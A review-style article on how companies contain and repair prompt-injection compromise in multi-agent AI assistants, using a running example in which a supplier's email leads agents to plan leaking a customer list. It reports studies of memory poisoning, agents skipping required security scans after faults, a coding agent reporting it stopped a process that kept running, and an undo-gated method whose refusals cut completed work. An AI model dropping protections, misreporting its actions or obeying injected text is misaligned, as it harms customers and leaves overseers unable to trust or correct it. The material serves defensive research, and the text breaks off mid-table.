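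The researchers compared methods on a workflow that was supposed to stop, for reasons such as a tool failure or a timeout, before it sent its email.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the task | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Replaying from a checkpoint sent duplicate emails because the agent no longer had a record of those it had already sent. A newer method and two older ones sent no duplicates, but the older ones needed more custom code for each tool. Every method delivered all 500 intended emails.

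In a separate test on 30 retail tasks, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. The agent completed 57% of tasks cleanly with Atomix and 53% with checkpoint replay, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the other methods, it completed at most 7% cleanly. Atomix added about 8 microseconds per step, which is negligible compared with the time a tool call takes.

Atomix relies on an accurate description of each tool. In sets of 200 trials, assigning the wrong class to a tool let 17 irreversible actions escape, and descriptions that covered too little of the affected data led to 66 conflicts. Even with correct descriptions, a task that needs to send two emails may fail after the first has gone.

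These tests involved faults, not attackers. Atomix doesn't assess whether an action makes sense, and it approved all 22 invalid actions until the researchers added a check for them. If the mailer followed the supplier's request without an error, Atomix would treat the task as a success and release the customer list.

### How Cordon checks a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines delayed release with a check on where the content of each action came from. In the office assistant example, it would handle the supplier's email as follows.

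1. It intercepts each tool call before it runs and assigns it to the current task. If it can't tell what a tool will change, it rejects the call or records that the tool is outside its protection.
2. It records which results contributed to later ones. This connects the order to the mailer with the supplier's email, and the attachment with the customer list.
3. It makes file changes in a shadow copy. Later steps in the task read this copy, while the real files stay as they were.
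4. It puts outgoing actions in an outbox, along with their destination, content, origin and authority.
5. It checks all the changes and waiting actions together against the user's request, the agent's authority and the company's policy. One rule forbids sending anything derived from secret data to an unauthorised destination.
6. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the waiting actions. It can also ask a person to approve a specific action.

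After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend an email unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

The fifth step uses information similar to the labels in FIDES, but Cordon can also examine what a command did before accepting the result. In one test, an agent's request to run a helper command looked harmless, but the command added data to an SSH configuration file. The change appeared in the shadow copy, and Cordon blocked it.

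In the main test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before they did any harm, while an unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five too late and missed 26. Chen, Dong and colleagues built the workflows and the stand-ins themselves, and Cordon's own rules defined what counted as a violation, so the comparison favours Cordon. Nobody tried to write an attack that would evade Cordon.

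When a person approved every risky action, the average task took 31.4 seconds with Cordon, 22.7% longer than the 25.6 seconds without it. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it. The researchers attribute this mainly to ending risky runs early, so there is little reason to expect harmless tasks to speed up. Cordon had little effect on how many harmless tasks agents completed. On one benchmark, they completed 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on another they completed 100% either way.

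Discarding file changes took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 trials. Two standard Git commands typically left 73 differences because they skipped files that Git wasn't tracking. A more thorough Git cleanup succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and failed when the agent had changed file permissions.

The false note about the supplier would be harder to stop. Cordon starts a new transaction for each task, so if the note passed the first check, it would already be in the real shared memory when the assistant acted on it three months later. The second check could connect the email to the supplier only if Cordon had kept a record of where the note came from.

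### Ten minutes in the outbox

A company that can't trace where data came from can still use a simple outbox that holds every email for ten minutes before sending it, so that someone can cancel it. Some mail programs let users "undo" a sent message by waiting a few seconds before they send it.

The mailer's ten-minute hold protects the customer list only if someone notices the compromise and responds before the hold ends. If the mailer queues the list at 10:00 and a monitor raises an alarm at 10:02, an employee has eight minutes to read the alarm and cancel the email. If the alarm sits behind hundreds of false ones, or nobody is at work, the list goes out at 10:10.

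For a company that sends 400 emails a day, the hold adds up to about 67 hours of delay per day. Many recipients won't notice, but a customer waiting on the phone for a document will.

The company could instead hold only emails that send company data to a new address. If there are eight of these a day, holding each for four hours adds a total of 32 hours of delay a day. That is less than half as much, and staff have 24 times as long to respond. The rule needs to cover email text as well as attachments, or the attacker could ask the mailer to paste the list into the message.

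The default when the hold ends also matters. The simple outbox sends the email if nobody acts, so an overworked team ends up approving emails it hasn't reviewed. Atomix and Cordon keep an action waiting until it passes their checks, which is safer for a customer list but can hold up urgent messages.

Some actions can't be held in a queue. The mailer can keep working while an email waits there, but the reader can't report on a web page until it has the contents. Since the request for the page may itself leak data, the company has to check the address before the reader opens it.

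### Which actions deserve a hold or approval?

Reversibility alone is a poor guide to whether an action needs approval. Sending a thank-you email is irreversible but rarely needs approval, while an incorrect payroll change could leave people unable to pay their rent before someone reverses it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat severity and authorisation as separate questions.

POLAR shows that refusing every change that lacks an undo can greatly reduce the work an agent completes. Before each change, POLAR searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse the change, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and refuses the change if the score is below 0.8. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on three types of customer service task. The average task score, which runs from 0 to 1, improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four models gained between 0.11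 and 0.18 on airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B's score on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure completed work, not prevented harm, so they show the drawbacks of refusing more clearly than the benefits.

A hold or an approval request is worth its cost when

$$p \times q \times L > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the action is hostile, $q$ the chance that the review catches it, $L$ the loss that nobody could repair afterwards, and $c$ the cost of the review and delay. If a leaked customer list would cost $1 million, one email in 100,000 would leak it, and a review catches half of the leaks, then reviewing every email saves an average of $5 per email. That may not cover the cost. If all the leaks occur among the 2% of emails that send company data to new addresses, reviewing only those saves $250 per email, which is probably enough to pay for a person's approval.

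The company can also reduce $L$ by changing the action. The coder can move files to a backup folder instead of deleting them, and the mailer can send a supplier the three records it needs instead of the full list.

### Is staging prevention or recovery?

If Cordon cancels an email in the outbox, the email never reaches anyone, so the outbox prevents the harm. Discarding the shadow copy is closer to recovery, because the agents have already changed the copy and may have relied on those changes in later steps. This recovery is unusually easy because the real files never changed. In both cases the agents are already compromised, and staging limits the consequences.

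An outbox can't back up a failed exit check, because both work only if every outgoing action passes through them. If the coder can open its own network connection, its upload never enters the outbox, and no rollback will bring the list back. Cancelling the email also leaves the supplier's request in the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator may respond to the failure by giving the job to the coder.

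## How are memory, messages and permissions repaired?

Restarting the orchestrator clears the supplier's request from its context, but the new session loads shared memory, where the note keeper may already have stored the request as a fact about the supplier. Restoring an old copy of the memory can remove that entry, but *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that reverting database rows doesn't remove corrupted reasoning from the context of an agent that has already read them.

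Yang and colleagues argue that "containment is not recovery" because the email's influence can also survive in files, plans, passwords and newly created agents.

### One note, three tasks

Suppose the supplier's email arrives on 1 June, and the note keeper records that this supplier receives the customer list every quarter. Three tasks read the note over the next ten days. On 11 June an employee spots the note, and the company suspends the coder and the mailer. The list hasn't left the company yet, but the note has affected two files and an access token, a string that lets a program log in without a password.

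| Item | Effect of the note | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| First task: write a guide to the company's suppliers | Added a false paragraph | Run the task again without the note |
| Supplier guide (first file) | Holds the false paragraph among genuine entries | Replace it with the new guide |
| Second task: automate the quarterly exports | Added an export of the customer list | Run the task again without the note |
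| Export program (second file) | Will send the list to the supplier on 30 June | Replace it with the new program |
| Access token for the customer database | The coder created it for the export program | Revoke it |
| Third task: tell the supplier when an order will arrive | None, because the date came from the order record | Keep the reply |

The company can repair the assistant in seven steps.

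1. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff copy the logs, the memory and its old versions, the agents' contexts and the list of active tokens to a place where no agent can write. If they deleted the note first, they could lose its link to the email.
2. **Find the earliest contaminated item.** They trace the note back to the email and move the email out of the inbox, so that no agent reads it again.
3. **Follow what the agents derived from it.** The note leads to the three tasks, and the first two tasks lead to the files and the token.
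4. **Revoke authority.** They disable the token and check the database's log for anyone who has used it.
5. **Repair or delete the contaminated items.** They delete the note and take both files out of use.
6. **Replay the affected work from clean inputs.** The assistant writes the guide and the export program again from the employees' original requests.
7. **Verify the protected property.** Staff confirm that the database refuses the old token and that the assistant, when asked for this quarter's exports, leaves out the customer list.

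The company should disable any token it already knows about without waiting for the fourth step. Tracing helps it find the tokens it doesn't know about. If the log shows that a stranger has used a token to download the list, repairing the assistant can't undo that disclosure.

### Rewind, repair, replay

This procedure comes from earlier work on ordinary computers. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) built an email store that operators could rewind, repair and replay. The operator first restores the whole store to its state before the damage, then fixes the cause, for example by installing a missing virus filter. The system then replays what users did in the meantime, such as receiving and deleting mail. The filter now stops the virus, and users keep the work they did after the damage. If the replay changes something a user has already seen, the system leaves a message explaining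 why.

The cause of a failure has to be repaired before the agent is run again, or the failure will recur. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents that wander from their task. Rerunning an agent from an earlier point will probably work if it went wrong by chance, but if the cause was a poisoned document that is still in the mailbox, the agent will read it again. The paper suggests giving the new run a record of what went wrong. Moving the document out of the agent's reach is safer, because it doesn't depend on the agent heeding a warning.

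Retro (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) repairs a Linux computer after a break-in without replaying every action. During normal use, it records a graph of which actions read and changed which files. After an attack, the administrator identifies the unwanted action. Retro restores whatever that action changed, then re-executes only the later actions whose inputs are now different. If a re-executed action produces the same result as before, Retro doesn't need to follow its effects further.

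Suppose an attacker adds an account to the file that lists a computer's users, and an administrator later adds a legitimate account to the same file. Restoring the version from before the attack would remove both accounts. Retro can remove the attacker's account and keep the legitimate one.

The office assistant's third task needs the same treatment. The note was in the mailer's context when it wrote to the supplier about the delivery, so a cautious trace would mark the reply as contaminated. Staff can rerun the task with the note removed and sending disabled, then compare the two replies. If both give the same date, staff can leave the original as it is.

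The comparison is harder with language models than with ordinary programs because a model may word its answer differently each time. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for repairing agents' shared memory, reports that model outputs varied even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Someone has to decide whether two replies mean the same thing. This is easy for a delivery date, but two versions of a ten-page supplier guide could have one harmful difference among hundreds of harmless ones.

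### Finding the first contaminated item

A compromise often begins earlier than the first item someone notices. An employee might first notice the export program, which came from the note, which came from the email. If the company deletes only the program, the next request for quarterly exports will produce another one.

El Hamraoui and colleagues search backwards through a record of the agent's steps, from a suspected starting point that a separate detector supplies. A small language model judges whether each step fits the task. For each step that doesn't, it lists the changes the agent made and looks up whether they are reversible. The search stops only after a set number of consecutive steps fit the task, because a compromised agent can take an innocent-looking step by accident. The system rolls back the agent's message history if the agent only read data after departing from the task,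 and calls in a person if the agent changed anything.

This search suits an agent that goes wrong in the middle of a task. It would probably miss the origin of the false note, because days of ordinary work separate the email from the export program, and the search would stop when it reached a run of harmless steps. A record of the note's source would let staff trace the export program directly to the note and the note to the email.

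Without that record, they might have to read through the memory looking for suspicious entries. *MemPoison* (2026) explains that this can fail because not all poisoned memories are openly harmful. A check when memories are written can often stop the ones that are. Others lie dormant until an ordinary event triggers them, or look plausible individually and do harm only when an agent retrieves them together. For example, a reviewer could reasonably approve one note saying that the supplier handles the company's reconciliation and another saying that reconciliation partners receive the customer list.

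### Following what came from it

Staff must then decide what counts as derived from the note. They will catch every rephrased copy if they include everything an agent wrote after reading it, but if the orchestrator read the note on 1 June, they would also include nearly all the assistant's work since then. If they include only items an agent marked as based on the note, they will keep more good work but miss any copy whose source the agent failed to record.

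Missing records matter more as the chain gets longer. Suppose the log captures each derivation with probability $r$, independently of the others, and a copy lies $k$ derivations away from the note along a single chain. Then

$$P(\text{the trace reaches the copy}) = r^k .$$

With $r=0.95$, the trace reaches a copy three derivations away 86% of the time and one ten derivations away 60% of the time.

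Researchers rarely collect the evidence that such a trace needs. Yang and colleagues found 20 evaluations that recorded full traces of what the agents did, but only one reported an explicit graph of how the events depended on one another. An ordinary log might show that an agent read a note at 10:02 and wrote a file at 10:05, but not whether the note affected the file. Even a dependency graph doesn't prove that one event caused another, so Yang and colleagues recommend testing the suspected path by replaying the events or removing one.

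### Authority that outlives its source

The access token still works after the export program is deleted. Anyone who copied the token can still log in to the customer database, and so can any agent that has it in its context. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a key that staff had removed from a public file but never revoked.

An agent can also use one token to obtain others. If the coder used the first token to create a second account, disabling that token leaves the account active. Staff therefore need to trace permissions as they do notes and files. Yang and colleagues warn that revocation may not recover authority that has already spread.

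New agents make this harder. Suppose the coder started a helper agent to run the export. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, such a helper can receive its parent's chat history and tool settings, along with its login details as a fallback, according to *When Child Inherits* (2026). The paper writes the hostile text as $\epsilon$ and the memory of agent $a$ as $m(a)$. If every new agent receives a full copy of its parent's memory, then

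$$\epsilon \in m(a_0) \;\Longrightarrow\; \epsilon \in m(b)\quad\text{for every descendant } b \text{ of } a_0 .$$

In the worst case, therefore, restarting the coder would leave the hostile text in its helper and in any helpers that the helper had started. But if the coder gives the helper only a short description of its job, and that description doesn't include the hostile text, the helper starts without it.

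*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) suggests that common coding agents make this cleanup difficult. It tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which run commands on a developer's computer. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder whenever its parent could, and only then, so it had the same authority even if the developer meant to give it a smaller job.

The second finding is that an agent may fail to stop a background task. Codex CLI stopped the process. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running in all five runs. Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. An operator who relied on the agent's task list could believe that the export program had stopped while it was still waiting for 30 June. Staff should check the operating system's process list instead.

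### Repairing shared memory

MemTX keeps the records this kind of repair requires. It stores each memory item with its source, its permissions and links to the items it was derived from. When someone withdraws an item, MemTX follows the links to everything derived from it and handles each type of item differently.

- It revokes any belief that depended on the item, such as "this supplier is entitled to the customer list".
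- It takes summaries, profiles and shared copies out of use until an agent can rebuild them from sources that are still valid.
- It marks any reversible action for compensation, and records an irreversible one as a leaked effect.

MemTX only records that an action needs compensation. Another part of the system, or a person, has to issue the refund or cancel the booking.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 scripted cases. In 60 of them, something such as a false tool result or an outdated value had corrupted the shared memory. The other 30 checked that the system still allowed legitimate work. With four of the five language models, MemTX handled between 81% and 96% of cases correctly, more than any of the eight alternatives. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, it handled 75.6% correctly, while a version of Cordon to which Li and colleagues had added cascading repair handled 77.8%.

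That version of Cordon helps separate the value of the repair from that of MemTX's other features. Adding the repair let Cordon handle 14 more of the 90 cases, both with GPT-5.5 and with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues wrote both the cases and their own version of Cordon, so the comparison probably favours their approach. Still, the gain was just as large with the stronger model, which suggests that better models don't make this kind of repair unnecessary.

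In a second test, the systems used their repaired memories in 24 refund cases. With GPT-5.5, MemTX completed all 24 without a wrong refund. The extended version of Cordon completed half of them and caused harm in a quarter.

Removing the false items didn't always restore a correct belief. In two harder cases with long chains of derived beliefs, MemTX withdrew everything it should have, but no correct belief replaced the final one within the allowed number of steps. The office assistant could similarly end up with no false note about the supplier but also no usable supplier guide.

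A deletion can also leave the memory in an inconsistent state. *MemTxn* (2026), which describes a different system from MemTX, gives the example of a shop's returns policy. The memory holds a 14-day version and a newer 30-day version, but after a fault, its pointer to the current policy refers to a third version that doesn't exist. An agent that asks for the current policy therefore gets nothing, even though both stored versions are intact. MemTxn restores the last complete state that agents could use, including the pointer, so the 30-day policy becomes current again. Staff who delete the false note by hand could cause the same problem if the supplier guide or a search index still refers to it.

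Other researchers try to repair memory without a record of where each item came from. Yang and colleagues' review covers self-healing memory. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) present DREAM, which weakly reactivates stored memories, looks for unusual patterns in how they respond, suppresses the suspicious ones and reinforces the rest. They report that DREAM cut the success of backdoor attacks by more than 95%. In these attacks, a poisoned memory takes effect only when a trigger appears. DREAM could help a company that didn't record where its memories came from, but suppressing a memory doesn't correct the files and tokens that agents have already derived from it.

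### Full rollback or selective repair

Suppose the assistant has made 600 changes to its notes and files since 1 June, and six of them resulted from the email. The company could restore the copy it saved on 31 May. This removes all six, including any that nobody has found, but it also discards 594 good changes. The access token will still work afterwards, because it is stored on the database server, not in the assistant's memory. The company also has to choose the right date. If the supplier had sent an earlier email in April, the copy from 31 May might contain a false note too.

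Selective repair keeps the 594 good changes but may not find all six bad ones. Suppose the note keeper read the supplier guide on 5 June and wrote that "reconciliation partners get our contact data each quarter", without recording a source. Tracing changes back to the email would miss this note, and so would searching for the supplier's name or "customer list". When an employee next asks for the quarterly exports, the assistant could write the same program again.

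MemTX never repairs a derivation that nobody recorded, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In one group of their tests, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it, and every method failed every case with every model. Li and colleagues found that MemTX can block such a summary if the agent declares its source, but GPT-5.5 copied the text without declaring one. These tests concerned private data rather than poisoned notes, but repair depends on the same links between a summary and its source.

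A company could have the software that supplies an agent's context log everything the agent reads, rather than rely on the agent to declare its sources. The note keeper's rephrased sentence would then be linked to the guide even if the note keeper didn't mention it. But, as in the third task, the log would also link the guide to many notes it hadn't influenced.

Repairs that don't use rollback can also damage good memories. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of models, agent software and memory systems. On average, the repair removed the poison in 86.3% of the successfully poisoned cases, kept the harmless memories in 62.5%, and did both in only 56.1%. In about 30% of cases, the repair removed the poison but lost something the user needed, which a study that measured only removal would have counted as a success.

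The company could combine the two approaches by restoring the copy from 31 May, then bringing back each later change whose recorded sources are all clean. It would replay changes with a contaminated source and hold changes with no recorded source for a person to review. Better records from before the attack would reduce the work lost afterwards. If 30 of the 600 changes have no recorded source, the review might take an afternoon, but if 400 have none, the result is close to a full rollback.

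### Replaying a conversation with PropGuard

PropGuard, which Yan and colleagues introduced in May 2026, repairs a discussion among agents after hostile text has spread through it. It builds a graph in which each point is one agent in one round. Arrows connect each point to the same agent's point in the next round and to the points of agents that used its message. Each point stores the agent's answer, the messages it received, its memory and its tool results.

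PropGuard first scores each point using only the agents' answers, which takes little compute, and picks the three most suspicious. A small language model then explores the graph from each of these. At each step, it either moves to a neighbouring point or stops. Yan and colleagues trained this model on simulated attacks, rewarding it for finding the points that the attack had affected.

A second model then identifies which of the selected points are harmful and whether each problem came from a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself. PropGuard repairs only the sources, which are the harmful points that no other harmful point leads to. For example, it may clean a memory entry or fetch a tool result again. It then replays everything downstream in order, so that later agents respond to the corrected text.

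Yan and colleagues let the agents talk for three rounds before applying the defence, so the results measure repair after the attack has spread. The table shows results for agents arranged in a chain, all using GPT-4o-mini. The last two columns give the share of tasks on which the group as a whole withstood the attack.

| Attack | Agents compromised, no defence | Agents compromised, PropGuard | Tasks protected, no defence | Tasks protected, PropGuard |
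|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 52.0% | 16.0% | 46.7% | 75.0% |
| Misleading prompts, exam questions | 40.7% | 12.3% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Misleading prompts, mathematics | 24.7% | 8.0% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| Hostile tool results | 44.0% | 6.3% | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Poisoned memory | 29.3% | 6.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% |

G-Safeguard cuts a suspicious agent's links to other agents. On the common-sense questions, it also protected 75.0% of tasks even though it left more agents compromised, so repairing more agents doesn't always change the group's answer.

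In another experiment, Yan and colleagues compared repair with removal more directly. With the agents in a random arrangement, they replaced the repair step with one that only cut out the harmful points. The share of tasks protected fell from 83.3% to 76.7% for misleading prompts, from 96.7% to 86.7% for tool attacks, and from 93.3% to 85.0% for poisoned memory. All the published task rates are multiples of one sixtieth, so each setting probably had 60 tasks, which would make these differences only four to six tasks each. Still, protection fell for all three attacks, which fits the idea that removing an agent's contribution also removes whatever was useful in it.

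In one worked example, PropGuard recovered from an attack through poisoned memory even though the three most suspicious points all belonged to honest agents that the attackers had misled. The exploring model followed the messages back and found every attacker, but it also wrongly identified one honest agent as a source of the attack. PropGuard had that agent write its answer again too, and the group reached the correct answer.

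Selective replay may still have to repeat most of a run. In another example, eight agents discussed an exam question, and three of them pushed a wrong answer from the first round. One of the three sent its messages to all seven others. If they all used those messages, every agent's state from the second round onward depended on a source of the wrong answer, so PropGuard had to replay the whole discussion except the honest agents' first answers. An orchestrator that reads everything would have the same effect in the office assistant.

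PropGuard replays answers, memory and tool results, but it doesn't reverse actions in the outside world, such as an email the mailer has already sent. A replay with live tools could also send duplicate emails, as checkpoint replay did in the Atomix tests. The company should replay with outgoing actions switched off, compare the result with what the assistant did, and decide which actions still need correcting.

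### Checking the repair

The company should verify the repair in several ways, because each check can miss a different problem. It should first confirm that no active note, file or plan is derived from the email. Li and colleagues tested MemTX for this property by having software check 5.5 million states of a small version of the system. The software found no violations in the final version, although earlier checks had exposed a fault that left some derived items unrepaired. The result covers only MemTX's records, so it doesn't rule out an unrecorded copy or an export program that is still running.

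Staff can check permissions by trying the old token, looking for accounts created with it, and confirming that no helper agent is still active. They can test the assistant's behaviour by giving it a customer list of invented names and asking again for the quarterly exports. If any invented name appears in an outgoing message, the repair has failed. They should also ask the assistant about genuine suppliers to check whether the repair has deleted anything the company needs.

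Even if the behavioural test comes back clean 30 times in a row, the leak rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The tests also cover only the situations that staff think of. A dormant note like those *MemPoison* describes might take effect only when this supplier sends an invoice at the end of a quarter. A company that repairs its assistant on 11 June should therefore rerun the tests with an invoice and a simulated date of 30 June.

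## Does recovery work when agents carry it out?

Agents already handle some repair steps for staff, such as retrying failed tool calls, returning to earlier checkpoints and searching logs for the cause of a fault. Whether they succeed depends on what counts as recovery, and tests of recovery measure three different things.

Recovery can mean finishing the task, restoring the earlier state or restoring security, and an agent can do one without the others. When the connection fails while the mailer is sending an invoice, the mailer has finished the task if the customer ends up with one invoice. It has restored the earlier state if the assistant's files and notes match the copy saved before the attempt. It has restored security if every protection that applied before the fault applies again and, after an attack, nothing the attacker planted still influences the system. Restoring the files from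 31 May, for example, would leave the supplier's access token working, and a mailer that skips a malware scan to send the invoice finishes its task with less protection than before.

### Finishing the task after a fault

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a common fault in which a server makes a change but the agent never receives confirmation. If the change was a payment, the agent can't tell whether it went through and may pay twice if it tries again.

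The researchers ran each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with the fault, so that they could measure recovery only on tasks the agent had shown it could do. In 2,880 pairs of runs, two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, completed 83.5% of tasks without the fault. With the fault, they completed 46.7% of the tasks they had completed without it. Sah and colleagues report a similar gap with commercial models. The faults were accidental, and no test included an attacker.

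| Method | Recovered, among tasks the agent could do normally | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|---|
| Retry up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Keep a local journal of attempted changes | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| Attach a fixed reference number to each change | 53.5% | 45.4% |

The reference number lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Only three of the 12 test tasks used servers that did this, and on those three the agents always recovered and never duplicated an action. On five other tasks, every retry method duplicated the action every time. The journal didn't help because it recorded what the agent had attempted, not what the server had done. Much of the gap therefore comes from the services the agents used, and a better model wouldn't close it unless it could check what the server had done.

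*Recovery-Bench* also found that skill at recovery differs from skill at fresh tasks. It starts agents in the middle of failed runs, with the damaged environment and the misleading history still in place. GPT-5 did relatively poorly on fresh terminal tasks but improved significantly in these recovery tests. Scores on fresh tasks are therefore not a reliable basis for choosing a model for repair work.

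### Restoring the context and the files together

When an agent deletes a file by mistake, the file is gone and the agent's context now contains a plan based on the mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files together as a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of what it has learned. The software restores the context and files, adds the summary and lets the agent continue.

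AgentRewind was tested on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist. After each attempt, the agent was told only the first requirement it had failed. Agents that carried on from their mistakes completed 62.2% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with GPT-5.4 mini. AgentRewind did better with both models. It also did better than restarting from scratch with notes from earlier attempts, and better than having a second model review each action for safety.

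These tests again had no attacker, and they measured task completion. AgentRewind restores files in the agent's workspace but can't undo network requests or changes to outside services. It also relies on the agent to notice that something went wrong, which a compromised agent may never do. The office assistant saw no sign of failure when it carried out the supplier's request, because every step worked.

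If the supplier's email has misled the agent, the agent may also write "this supplier receives the customer list" in its summary, and the software will keep that claim after returning to the checkpoint. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to limit what the agent remembers after a rollback. A separate reviewer model inspects the run at intervals, even if the agent hasn't asked for help. The retained memory leaves out claims about the current state, and anything the agent observed as a result of undone actions needs checking again. The method improved average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on tasks without an attacker. It should remove outdated claims, but it could still keep a false rule about suppliers as a lesson.

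Agents have had less success cleaning up after attackers. *SecRespond* (2026) tests whether they can investigate and repair a computer that someone has already broken into. They could find the problems that alerts pointed to, but they struggled to search the disk for others and to finish the repair. In the office assistant, such an agent might delete the export program but miss the note that led to it.

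### When a protection fails

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) stud ies what agents do when a protective step stops working. Suppose an agent must scan a report for sensitive data before uploading it, and the scanner is unavailable. The agent can wait, find another scanner or stop. It can also upload the report without a scan, which completes the task but drops the protection. Ma and colleagues call this last option a workflow security downgrade.

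An attacker can lead an agent to take an unsafe route without writing any instructions for the model to follow. In this threat model, the attacker can only make a protective service fail for a while, for example by using up a request quota that several programs share. The agent then chooses the unsafe route itself, so there is no injected text for a filter to detect.

Researchers tested seven models on 12 tasks. File edits required a backup of the original, uploads required a scan and authorisation, and database queries required an access check. In some runs, the researchers made the protective service fail. In others, they injected faults at random or injected none.

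| Condition | Runs that lost a protection for any reason | Runs that dropped a protection after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 84 of 251 (33.5%) | Not applicable |
| Random faults | 37.2% | 9 of 247 (3.6%) |
| Faults in the protective service | 49.4% | 41 of 249 (16.5%) |

Of the 50 runs with a downgrade, 39 still completed the task, so a test that checked only the result would have counted them as successes. Random faults often missed the step that mattered, which explains part of the difference between 41 and 9.

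Agents also skipped a required protection in a third of the runs without faults, which is just as worrying. In the other two conditions, subtracting the downgrades leaves about a third of runs with a skipped protection, so faults appear to add to a steady rate of skipped steps. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults it had worked without protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept every protection in its 36 runs with targeted faults.

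In a second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, Ma and colleagues found that making the failure clearer to the agent had little effect. Agents downgraded in 30% of runs when the service reported an explicit failure and in 34% when it reported an unknown result. In 68 runs, an agent checked a signed record, learned that the protection was not in place, and went ahead anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro downgraded in 7 of 36 runs after one failure and in 20 of 36 after three, but repeated failures made no clear difference to Qwen Plus.

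### Attaching the condition to the effect

Telling the agent about the failure didn't reliably prevent it, so Ma and colleagues built ARGUS, which enforces the protections outside the model. If a workflow includes a scan before an upload, an agent that replaces the workflow can omit the scan. ARGUS attaches the scan requirement to the upload itself, so it applies however the agent reaches that step.

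The company first writes a contract $P$ that lists the conditions for each kind of action. When the agent proposes action $a$ in state $s$, ARGUS looks up the conditions $O(P,a,s)$ and compares them with the evidence $E$ it has collected. The conditions still outstanding are

$$U=\{\,o\in O(P,a,s) : o \text{ is not satisfied by } E \text{ in } s\,\},$$

and the action can go ahead only if $U$ is empty.

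The evidence applies to one exact version of a file and one destination. If the scanner fails after the user authorises an upload, the authorisation remains valid, but the scan still has to be completed. If someone edits the file after a successful scan, the scan no longer counts.

An agent looking for another route can submit a plan, which ARGUS tests on copies. A plan that copies a file before editing it passes because the original survives, but one that copies the file after editing it fails, even though both use the same two tools and leave a backup file. ARGUS rechecks the conditions right before each real action, in case a file or permission has changed since the plan passed.

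In a separate test, agents violated a protection 97 times in 288 runs without enforcement and never in 576 runs with it. Ma and colleagues note that a gate covering every sensitive operation should allow no violations, so the result shows that the gate worked in their test environment, not that a company could build one around all its own tools.

After the protective service failed, agents completed more tasks when ARGUS gave them guidance as well as blocking unsafe actions. With blocking alone, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. When ARGUS also listed the missing conditions and how to meet them, the model completed 21 of 33. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The agents had the same tools in both versions. ARGUS accepted only 23 complete plans in the whole test, so most of the improvement came from the guidance rather than from trying plans out in advance.

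ARGUS was tested on 112 scripted cases in which someone's authority expired or changed after the agent made its plan. The basic version rejected none of the resulting actions, while a version that also checked the current permission each time rejected all 112.

ARGUS depends on the contract, on the code that performs each action, and on every sensitive action going through ARGUS. It also assumes that nothing changes between the final check and the action. It cannot enforce a condition that is missing from the contract. In the office assistant, the customer list could pass a malware scan and go out under a valid permission to an address the supplier chose, unless the contract also restricted who may choose recipients. An attacker who can keep the scanner offline can stop all uploads, although for a customer list this is usually better than uploading it unscanned.

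### What a checkpoint leaves out

Restoring a checkpoint returns an agent to its state before it acted, but doesn't undo the effects of its actions on the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays Bob $500 and then crashes because a service Bob controls sends back a faulty receipt. The software restores the agent to a point before the payment, and the agent pays again. The bank would normally recognise the repeat by its reference number, but the model writes a new request with a new number after the restore, so the bank treats it as a new payment.

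In an experiment with simulated services, all 10 checkpoint restores produced a duplicate payment, and 10 runs without a restore produced none. Software should therefore create each payment's reference number and store it where restoring a checkpoint can't overwrite it.

Permissions can come back in the same way. Suppose a manager issues a single-use code to approve deleting one customer's records. After the deletion, restoring an earlier checkpoint puts the code back in the agent's context and removes the record of its use. In both trials where the server checked only that the code was genuine, it accepted the code again for a different customer. When the server kept its own list of used codes, it refused every attempt to reuse one.

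Zheng and colleagues also propose software that logs irreversible actions. After a restore, it would use a model to compare new requests with the log. They haven't built it, and an attacker might mislead the model. Keeping a list of used codes on the server is simpler and doesn't depend on a model.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 checkpoint systems in *Safe to Resume?* and found five ways a restore can work as designed and still be unsafe.

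| What goes wrong | Example in the office assistant |
|---|---|
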